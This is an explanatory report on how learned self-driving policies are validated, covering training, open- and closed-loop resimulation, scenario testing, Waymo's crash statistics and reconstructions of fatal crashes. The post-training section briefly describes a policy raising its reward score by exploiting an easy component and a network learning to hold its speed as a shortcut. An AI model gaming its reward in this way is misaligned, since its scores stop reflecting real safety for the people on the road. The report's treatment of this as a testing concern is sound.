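# Validating neural-network driving policies with simulation, resimulation and data-driven scenario testing

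## What a learned driving policy is and the ways it can be tested

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns what the car senses into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers used to write most of it by hand, but in many current systems it is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using recordings of driving. Validation means gathering evidence that the policy drives safely enough for its intended use. It matters most for an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without human supervision.

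### From separate modules to one network

The older design divides driving into stages. A perception module finds the lanes, vehicles and people around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, this design is attractive because each module has a clear technical objective and its failures are relatively easy to interpret. However, engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and each hand-over between modules loses information that was in the original sensor data.

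An end-to-end model is a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Many such models still produce intermediate results, such as a map of the occupied space around the car, but training shapes those results to serve the final plan. For example, the model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes two seconds of camera images and of the car's own motion, and produces a path for roughly the next six seconds and a written explanation of the manoeuvre. The path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart.

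### Training by imitation, then by reward

Training usually begins with imitation. Developers cut recordings of human driving into pairs, each with an observation o (what the sensors registered) and a target y (what the human driver did next). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the general form. For N such pairs, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

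(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ))

where π is the policy and L measures the mismatch between its output and the human's action, for instance the distance between two paths. The quantity of driving varies enormously. NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours from more than 1,700 cities for Alpamayo-R1. At the small end, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a policy with 68 million weights, which the research group trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors.

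A network trained by imitation can get a low mismatch with recorded driving by holding its current speed, because most driving is uneventful and a car's current speed is then the best guess at its speed a moment later. Such a network brakes too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI tries to block this shortcut by withholding the speed reading until the network has learned to interpret the camera images. Recordings of competent drivers also contain few recoveries from mistakes, so a small error can carry the car into positions that the training data hardly covers, and the errors then compound.

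Developers therefore often add a second stage called post-training, which commonly uses reinforcement learning. In the version used for Alpamayo-R1, the network produces several outputs for the same situation, a rule scores each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The motion part of the score penalises distance from the human's path, collisions with obstacles, and jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that passengers find uncomfortable. The developer can also run the policy in a simulator and score the consequences of its actions, which NVIDIA's AlpaGym training framework is designed to do. However, a higher score need not mean better driving. Yang and colleagues warn that a score built from several components can rise because the policy exploits an easy one, which is a good reason to test a policy on something other than the score used to train it.

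Neither stage produces a rule that anyone could read. In a hand-written planner, a reviewer can find the line that makes the car brake for a person in its path, compare it with the requirements and correct it. In a trained network, the same behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and no single weight corresponds to the rule. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that NVIDIA has released openly, has 34 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues note that failures in a unified model can be harder to debug than failures in a modular one, and that even when the model performs well, it can be unclear which internal part is responsible. Researchers have begun to look for meaningful structure inside such networks, for example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). For now, though, most of the evidence comes from putting the policy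 in a situation and observing what it does.

### One recording and the questions it leaves open

Much of this testing uses logs, which are recordings of real drives that include sensor data, the car's own motion and the motion of other road users. Suppose a log comes from a narrow street. A human is driving at 30 km/h past a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 15 metres ahead, sees the car and freezes in the lane. The driver takes one second to react, brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) and stops after about 13.3 metres, 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

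Something similar happened with a driverless car in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles near a school, into the path of an empty car operated by the taxi company Waymo. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's model.

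A log can supply the first of those two speeds, but the second is an estimate of what would have happened with a human driver, which the recording alone cannot settle. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about human reactions and on where the comparison starts. Waymo places its imagined driver in the "same situation", which appears to include the approach at 17 mph. When NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation, it listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity, and a careful driver might have slowed down for those before the child appeared.

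Testing a new policy on an old log raises the same difficulty, since the policy was not driving when the log was made. Resimulation is the general term for running new or changed driving software on a recorded real situation. The main choice in resimulation is whether the policy's output can move the ego vehicle, which is the car the tested policy controls.

### Open-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy's output does not affect what it sees next. The tester feeds the policy recorded images up to the moment when a pedestrian appears, then compares the resulting plan with what the human driver did. A common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same instants. These tests cost little to run, are repeatable and use large amounts of real sensor data.

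Scoring a plan by its average distance from the human's recorded positions can favour a plan that hits the pedestrian over one that stops in time. Suppose two policies in the van example brake exactly as hard as the human did. One starts 0.3 seconds later than the human and would hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. The other starts 0.5 seconds earlier than the human and would stop almost 6 metres short. Over a six-second plan, the late policy is on average about 1.8 metres from the human's recorded positions, and the early one about 3.2 metres. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) works through a similar case on a faster road, where the recorded car was doing 100 km/h. Slowing to 70 km/h within the lane produces an error of 18.75 metres, while a 1.8-metre swerve that takes the car off the road produces an error of 0.90 metres.

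A policy that learned the shortcut in training can also score well on this measure. For most of the log, before the pedestrian appears, continuing at 30 km/h matches the recording perfectly. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a car's past motion alone was enough to do well on open-loop benchmarks.

Some tests partly address this limitation. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, simulates the policy's plan for a few seconds and checks whether the car collides, stays on the road and makes progress, so the late-braking plan would fail. In NAVSIM's original version, however, the policy plans only once, from recorded images, and the scene does not respond to the car. Yang and colleagues therefore class that version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures. It cannot show whether a policy that misjudged the pedestrian at first would have corrected itself a fifth of a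 second later.

### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so change what it senses next. The policy that brakes late now reaches the pedestrian, and a policy that hesitates has a chance to recover. Driving on a public road is also closed-loop, but testers can't stage a member of the public stepping out from behind a van, so repeated trials need either a simulator or a test track with a dummy. Once the car departs from what the human driver did, the log no longer shows how other road users would behave or what the car would see from its new position, so a simulator has to supply both.

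Log replay is the simplest way to meet the first need. Other road users repeat their recorded motion and do not react to the ego vehicle. *Alpamayo-R1* describes closed-loop trials in which vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths. In the van example, the pedestrian steps out and freezes at the same instant in every run, even if the ego vehicle has slowed to walking pace and a real person would have kept walking. Replay can also be too lenient. A policy that had driven at 40 km/h instead of 30 for the previous ten seconds would be past the van before the pedestrian moved, and the run would count as a success.

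Many simulators now render new sensor views from a neural reconstruction, a 3D model of the scene learned from the recording. If the policy steers half a metre to the left, the simulator can show the street from there. It can use only what the sensors captured, however. From further left, the cameras would have seen round the van sooner, but the log has no images of the pedestrian while the van was in the way. The simulator must therefore either show the pedestrian too late or rely on an assumption about where the person was standing.

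A world model is a generative network that predicts the next sensor data from past data and the car's actions. Given the first seconds of the log, it could continue the scene with a pedestrian who steps back, with two pedestrians, or in heavy rain. It can produce situations that nobody recorded, but its predictions then need checking too. Guan and colleagues caution that a world model can look plausible while missing rare interactions or the effects of the car's own behaviour, and they want the images and the behaviour validated separately. If a run ends without a collision, the policy may have braked well, or the generated pedestrians may jump out of the way more readily than real ones do.

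### How often a system fails, and where

A log records a single event. To test more broadly, engineers turn it into a scenario, which is a description of a traffic situation that can be run as a test, with a start, road users and a criterion for success. The description may be loose ("a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle"), give ranges of speed and distance, or fix every value. The values affect which success criterion is reasonable. If the human in the example drove at 40 km/h instead of 30, with the same reaction time and brakes, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. This driver could not meet a criterion of "no contact", so the tester has to decide whether to require a lower impact speed or a slower approach to the van. The international vocabulary standard for such tests, ISO (2022), describes developers testing a system before its public release on many scenarios,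 drawn from both ordinary driving and known difficult cases.

Testers group scenarios that share a feature into a subclass, or slice, and score it separately from the average. One slice might contain pedestrians who emerge from behind stopped vehicles, and another might contain stopped school buses. The long tail is engineers' term for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together matter for safety.

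How often a policy fails in the driving it will actually do is a separate question from which situations it fails in. Suppose a test contains 10,000 situations, drawn in the proportions in which they occur on the road, and 20 of them involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. A policy that fails in 10 of those 20 and nowhere else has a success rate of 99.9 percent, yet it fails half the time when a pedestrian steps out. The overall rate is correct, but it would be a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to let the car drive past a school.

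It is also a mistake to treat a policy's failure rate in difficult scenarios as its crash rate on the road. If a developer collects 1,000 variations of the van scenario and the policy fails in 10, the 1% failure rate applies only to that collection, which the developer chose for its difficulty. Guan and colleagues note that stress tests of this kind cannot by themselves establish average competence on normal routes. To estimate crashes per million miles, the developer would need to know how often people step out from behind vans, at what distances and in front of how fast a car. Those frequencies have to come from driving on real roads, where serious crashes are so rare that counting them takes a very large number of miles.

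## What Waymo's driverless miles can and cannot prove

Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Outsiders cannot calculate a meaningful crash rate for a company that reports its crashes but not its mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Waymo's count covers driving since September 2020 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

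According to Waymo's data page, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. That is about 180 injury crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 1,020. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, against about 58 at the human rate, or 95% fewer. These figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

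### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo must report to NHTSA any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight, while human drivers often settle a scrape without calling the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause an injury or inflate an airbag. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano says his team filters the data on human drivers by vehicle type, road type and location.

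The team takes police records from the counties where Waymo operates and counts the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets, leaving out freeways. It then divides that count by the miles passenger vehicles drove on those streets. Counting vehicles rather than crashes matters because the two methods give different rates. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is calculated per vehicle, so comparing it with a human rate based on crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

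Waymo then raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites. The study covers 56.7 million miles, so nearly four-fifths of the present total was driven after the period it analyzed. The largest reduction it found was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

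### The disputed choices

The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary by city. The correction has a moderate effect on the comparison. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the uncorrected human rate is about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or inflated airbags, although some of those probably go unreported too, so any bias there is likely to understate Waymo's advantage.

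Deciding which humans make a fair comparison is harder. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think that comparing these drivers' cars with new ones full of expensive sensors mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison because it wants to measure how its cars affect road safety today. It also points out that a crash rate for sober, attentive driving can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

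Older cars seem to explain little of the difference in injury claims between human drivers and Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's rate was 92% lower than the rate for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than the rate for those from model years 2018 to 2021.

Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could get hurt. But an airbag inflates whether or not the seat is occupied, and the rate of crashes that inflate an airbag in any vehicle is also 82% lower.

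Outside researchers have also found a reduction, though a less uniform one. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles in four cities. They counted only crashes that a typical driver would have reported to the police, so they had to judge each federal report individually. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22% of 736 reports on automated vehicles met this standard.

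On this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's data page shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be correct because they count different crashes over different periods, but the size of the benefit there clearly depends a good deal on which crashes one counts.

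Waymo's comparison leaves out some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo, so both rules appear to exclude this one. The contact rule has a reasonable basis, since police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, but it excludes harm that a badly placed stationary car can cause without being hit.

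### How many miles would be enough

Even with a perfect benchmark, a good record could be luck, especially when the event in question is rare. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 5%. A fleet that really did have a rate of r would then produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

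n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is set to that rate, n is about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), gives this figure and two much larger ones that people often quote without stating the questions they answer.

The first of these, 8.8 billion miles, is how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate, rather than only show that the rate is below some limit. After x deaths, the uncertainty in the measured rate is about 1.96/√x of the rate itself. Reducing it to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

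A fleet whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving, with 95% confidence, that it has a lower rate than human drivers. The distance is so long because the two rates, 0.87 and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, are close together. A larger advantage would take fewer miles to prove. Proving the same percentage advantage for injuries would also take far fewer miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

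| Goal | Miles needed for deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles needed for reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed all of the distances for injuries. The zero-failure formula does not apply because Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, but that is enough crashes to estimate the rate to within about 15%, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.57 and 0.77 per million miles. The human benchmark would have to be almost five times too high to account for the whole difference between the two rates, while the correction for unreported crashes raises the benchmark by a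 factor of only about 1.5. Waymo's cars very probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

The mileage can't yet show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. It is just short of the 275 million miles that would be needed even without a death, and the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found one death in the federal crash reports on Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human statistics include deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one.

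At the national human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so a single death is far from enough evidence to rule out a rate that high. With one death recorded, the distance required for 95% confidence rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and any further deaths from earlier years would raise it again.

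If Waymo's true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate, in line with its injury record, it would need about 580 million miles for a good chance of proving any improvement. Waymo (2026) put its total at 220 million miles in March. The fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and would need another year and a half at that pace. These figures are rough because the human rate is a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, and the rate on city streets may differ. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

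### What the total conceals

The zero-failure formula assumes that r stays constant. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption, although it may still be a useful approximation. Waymo's record spans almost six years, and the company pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions because dividing them would weaken the conclusions. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown.

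A pooled record, however, is slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. At about four million miles a week, the fleet would have about five injury crashes in the first week instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

Subtracting one published total from the next gives a rough view of recent performance. In Phoenix, Waymo reported 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over the 68.6 million miles through December 2025, and 0.56 over the 92.1 million through June 2026. This implies about 12 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, or 0.5 per million miles. That gives no sign that the cars got worse, but with only 12 crashes the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.9. Deaths are too rare for this method. A software version in service for three months would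 cover about 50 million miles, over which average human drivers would have about half a death, so seeing no deaths would prove almost nothing about that version's fatality rate.

The evidence from driverless miles also arrives after the decision to release the software, which it would ideally inform. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and they concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo has now covered almost that distance in under six years, but it did so by running a taxi service on public streets with a fleet that has grown to about 4,000 cars. The company describes its crash record as retrospective. It bases its decision to release a version on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is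 acceptable.

The same problem arises whenever the service moves into new conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Several hundred million miles on surface streets could not have shown whether the cars were ready for construction sites on freeways.

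An average can also hide a situation in which the cars drive badly. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo reports that its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Other drivers seem to be responsible for most of the rear-end crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo's own behaviour may have contributed, the mistake was almost always excessive caution.

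A narrow hazard can still go unnoticed in categories as broad as these. Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains some unusual situation in which human drivers have injury crashes at their average rate and Waymo's cars have them ten times as often. Over 271.3 million miles, this would add about one crash to Waymo's 180. Dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus, adds nothing to that total. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual situations and minor incidents.

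### Comparing each version with the last

A developer can check whether an update has made the driving worse without waiting for new mileage, by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and comparing the results. Software engineers call this regression testing. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) lists it among the ways to use simulation for safety. Waymo says it uses several methods to evaluate every candidate version against acceptance criteria before release.

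Testing both versions on the same recordings gives a far more sensitive comparison than crash counts do. On the road, the two versions meet different traffic, which may explain a difference between them. On shared recordings, only the situations where one version succeeds and the other fails affect the result. Suppose both versions run on 10,000 recorded situations, and the new one succeeds in 30 where the old one failed and fails in 10 where the old one succeeded. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 400. Engineers can also examine the 10 new failures individually before any passenger encounters them.

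A simple tally like this treats all 40 situations as equally important, which could be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. An update that fixed 30 faults that rare but made the cars worse at ten everyday manoeuvres would score better in the tally and still make the cars more dangerous.

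If the new version performs better than the old one on a well-chosen set of situations, the developer can argue that the old version's road record is partial evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that combine prior knowledge about a system with new results, which can sometimes justify confidence from limited data. The estimate depends on how good the prior knowledge is, and here that includes how closely results on recordings match results on the road, which the developer would have to measure. The recordings also come from drives made by the old version or a human, so if the new version has started to stop in odd places, they won't show the problems this causes for traffic behind it.

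## Replaying real crashes with the driving software in place of the human

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show how they compare with humans on fatal crashes. But police have investigated many fatal crashes involving human drivers, and a developer can use their records to rebuild a crash in a simulator and replace one of the drivers with its own software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a city in the Phoenix area where Waymo was already running driverless taxis. The software tested was from February 2021, so the results do not describe the cars now on the road.

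### Rebuilding a crash and replacing a driver

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. Waymo obtained records for 92 of them, including police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, data from the vehicles' event recorders. One of the 92 could not be used because the road had changed too much since the crash. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91, working out where each vehicle and person was before the impact and how fast they were moving. The firm did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for, so it had no reason to make them easy for the software.

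Waymo placed each reconstruction in a three-dimensional map of the same street. A reconstructed crash has no sensor data, unlike a driving log, so the simulator generated what Waymo's sensors would have registered, given their range, field of view and delays. It simulated the sensors' average performance and left out occasional bad readings. A policy that drives directly from camera images would also need a simulator that can render those images.

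In the study, the initiator of a crash is the party whose surprising action started the conflict, for example by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, and the responder is the party who had to react. Neither term implies legal fault. Waymo replaced one driver at a time and considered only drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders.

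If the software took over at the human's position, a difference in speed alone could prevent the crash. Suppose the human responder was driving 20 mph over the limit. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so it would reach the intersection after the other car had gone, and the run would wrongly count as an avoided crash. Waymo therefore simulated its car's approach without the other vehicle and adjusted the starting point so that the two would reach the same spot at the same moment. It then began the test run with the other vehicle still out of sensor range and let the software drive as it normally would. The other vehicle kept to its course without braking or swerving, even if the real driver had done so.

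### The results in Chandler

| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulated cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

Waymo ran each case five times and counted the worst outcome. The software never made a crash more severe.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without a large enough gap. Software will avoid most of these crashes simply by stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. The result still matters because these mistakes kill people, but a collection of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say Waymo looks for such mistakes by other methods, such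 as running new software on large numbers of recorded drives.

The responder cases are a harder test. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path. The software braked too late to avoid contact in those four but reduced the impact speed, in one case from 51 mph to 29 mph. The software avoided all ten crashes in which the responder had hit a pedestrian.

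In 20 of the 32 avoided responder crashes, the software needed no emergency braking or steering. It may have detected the danger earlier than a distracted human did. But the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, because police records rarely describe it. If a truck hid a pedestrian from the real driver but was missing from the simulation, the software had an easier task. Scanlon and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the data are not enough to tell them apart.

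The study also simulated each crash from a single reconstruction, although police evidence seldom establishes a vehicle's speed or position exactly. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses that a small change in either could have turned into collisions. The five repeated runs all started from the same reconstruction, so they tested only whether the software and simulator behaved consistently. A better method, which the study leaves for future work, would be to vary the uncertain speeds and positions across their plausible ranges and report how often the software avoids a crash.

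Even with perfect reconstructions, an 82% success rate would not prove that the software is better than a human, because Waymo chose only cases in which a human crashed. Suppose humans crash in 10% of 1,000 dangerous conflicts, and the software also crashes in 10%, regardless of whether the human did. If a tester replays only the 100 human crashes, the software will avoid about 90 of them. It would also crash in about 90 of the 900 conflicts where the human didn't, but the tester never runs those. The real bias would be smaller, because conflicts that are hard for humans are often hard for software too, but it always favors the software.

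### A model of an attentive human

One remedy is to put a second driver through the same conflicts. In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a simulated human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON also sets a higher standard than the original drivers, many of whom were impaired according to the police, and it is always attentive, which no real driver is.

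The model first has to decide when the human would react. An analyst marks the moment when a surprising event begins, such as a car starting to turn, and the moment when the danger has become clear. The time between them is the ramp-up time. The model then predicts

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

where Waymo estimates a and b from recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. A danger that develops gradually therefore gets a slower response than one that appears at once. When the simulated human brakes, the deceleration builds up over about 0.28 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The model also tries swerving left and right while braking, and Waymo counts whichever of the three manoeuvres turns out best. This favours the simulated human, since a real one would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

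In the Chandler cases, 16 conflicts required an emergency manoeuvre from the responder. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these crashes, and NIEON, the simulated human, avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but the software also had a lower injury risk in each of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of those six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

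NIEON models only the emergency reaction. Until the conflict begins, it has the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so any caution or carelessness in Waymo's approach affects both. In one Chandler crash, this made NIEON's result worse than the original human driver's. The human had been driving slightly below the speed limit, while NIEON, like Waymo's car, was driving exactly at the limit and did not brake in time to make up the difference.

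### Collision avoidance testing before release

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether new software is ready for driverless service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test Waymo ran before starting that service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test had more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and Waymo's car must respond. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

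Waymo's staff created most of the scenarios on a closed test track. Drivers acted out a conflict at a safe distance while a car recorded sensor data, and engineers then changed the other vehicles' speeds or positions in simulation to make a collision more likely. They created the most dangerous situations entirely in simulation.

The scenarios fall into 35 groups according to the type of conflict and the other road user. In every group, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury. This prevents good results at intersections from hiding bad ones with pedestrians. Waymo reports that the software passed, but it has not published the scores for each group, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

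Waymo also chooses how good the simulated human is. Raising *a* in the formula makes NIEON react more slowly, so the test is easier to pass. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo uses a faster-reacting human for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, and that it makes both standards stricter over time. That seems reasonable, but without the values of *a*, a reader can't tell how good a driver the software has to match to pass.

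The standard can also shift when the software's ordinary driving changes. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The change also affected when NIEON began its own emergency manoeuvre, because NIEON inherits the software's approach. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it despite the extra collisions, since the group still met the standard.

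Waymo checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft mannequins and the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. Waymo also compared its collection of scenarios with 419 simulated collisions, which showed what might have happened during road testing if a test driver had not taken over. The collection did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, and many of those involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. Engineers added scenarios to fill these gaps, but the high proportion of missed collisions suggests that other gaps remained.

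In this test, Kusano and colleagues leave out secondary crashes with vehicles that were not part of the original conflict, because estimating them would require predicting how other people react. If Waymo's car brakes hard for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it, the pedestrian scenario may still count as a success. The omission matters because in Understanding AI's review of Waymo's more serious crashes, most involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind.

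In the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues argue that simulating road users who don't react is cautious, because real drivers often brake before a crash, which makes it easier to avoid. That is a good argument for the two parties in the conflict, but it doesn't cover the car behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not intervened, and sometimes had to include other road users' responses to get a realistic result. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduced CrashSim, which generates crashes in which people form an intention, notice the risk and attempt an emergency response before the collision. Their responses are mostly braking, as in real crashes. A tester who uses such a model has to show that its simulated people behave realistically in the situations under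 test.

### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026 Waymo used a model of a human driver to defend its software after the Santa Monica collision described earlier. Its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to the model, a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but its description fits NIEON.

Waymo's statement gives no reaction times or distances, but the three speeds are enough for a rough calculation. Assume that both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at a constant 8 m/s². A car that slows from speed v₀ to speed v with deceleration a travels a distance of

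d = (v₀² − v²) / 2a

Waymo's car slowed from 7.6 m/s to about 2.7 m/s, which takes 3.16 metres. The simulated human slowed from 7.6 m/s to about 6.3 m/s, which takes 1.16 metres. The human therefore travelled 2 metres further before starting to brake, which takes 0.26 seconds at 7.6 m/s.

The whole difference between 6 mph and 14 mph thus amounts to braking about a quarter of a second earlier. The answer is almost the same if both cars build up their braking gradually, as NIEON does. Small changes in the assumed delay have a large effect on the impact speed:

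| Human's delay in braking, compared with Waymo's car | Human's impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 mph |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 0.26 seconds | 14 mph |
| 0.3 seconds | 15 mph |
| 0.4 seconds | 17 mph |

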